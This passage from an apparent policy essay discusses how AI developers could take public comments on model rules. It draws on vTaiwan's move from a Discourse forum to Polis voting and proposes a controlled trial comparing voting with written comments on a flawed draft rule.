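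Some reasons would also be risky to publish. If a researcher objects that a model refuses too many questions about toxins, a full explanation might show others which questions get through. The developer could give a general reason in public and the details to the panel. Such a procedure also couldn't handle every change, because developers can alter a model's behaviour far more often than an agency can amend a regulation, and they shouldn't have to wait a month to correct a dangerous fault. The promise would have to cover only changes to the published rules and let urgent ones take effect before comments are collected.

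The company could also abandon the promise. A regulator might treat a broken public commitment as deceiving customers, but it would then check only whether the company had replied, not how good the reply was. vTaiwan's accept-or-explain promise came from a government under heavy public pressure, and it faded when officials no longer needed the process. A developer that makes a similar promise after a scandal may find it just as easy to drop when attention moves elsewhere.

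### Comparing the methods on the same question

vTaiwan's early change of software is a rough comparison of written discussion and voting. At first it relied on a forum called Discourse, where people wrote posts and ministries replied. According to Barry, three volunteers worked full time to moderate it, and the number of people consulted averaged in the tens. After vTaiwan switched to Polis for this stage, participation rose a hundredfold and it no longer needed the moderators.

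That is strong evidence that voting attracts more people for less work, though the topics changed along with the software. It doesn't show whether officials noticed more of the real problems. The company law that parliament passed in three months came from the forum, with about 200 suggestions and 20 people meeting face to face.

A fair test would put the same draft through both methods. Researchers could write a chatbot rule with five deliberate flaws and recruit two similar groups, each with 500 members of the public and five people who know how companies test software. One group would vote in Polis and the other would send written comments. Two teams of officials who didn't know about the flaws would then revise the draft, each using one group's input. Both teams would get the same number of hours, because otherwise the team with the comments might find more flaws just by spending longer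 reading.

The researchers would count the flaws that each team had fixed. They would then show both revised rules to a new random sample, sort its members into opinion groups, and ask whether they could accept each rule as a whole. A third team could use both votes and comments, with the same number of hours, to test whether the combination is worth the extra reading. The researchers would need to repeat the trial with perhaps ten different drafts, because one unusually observant engineer could decide the result of a single trial.
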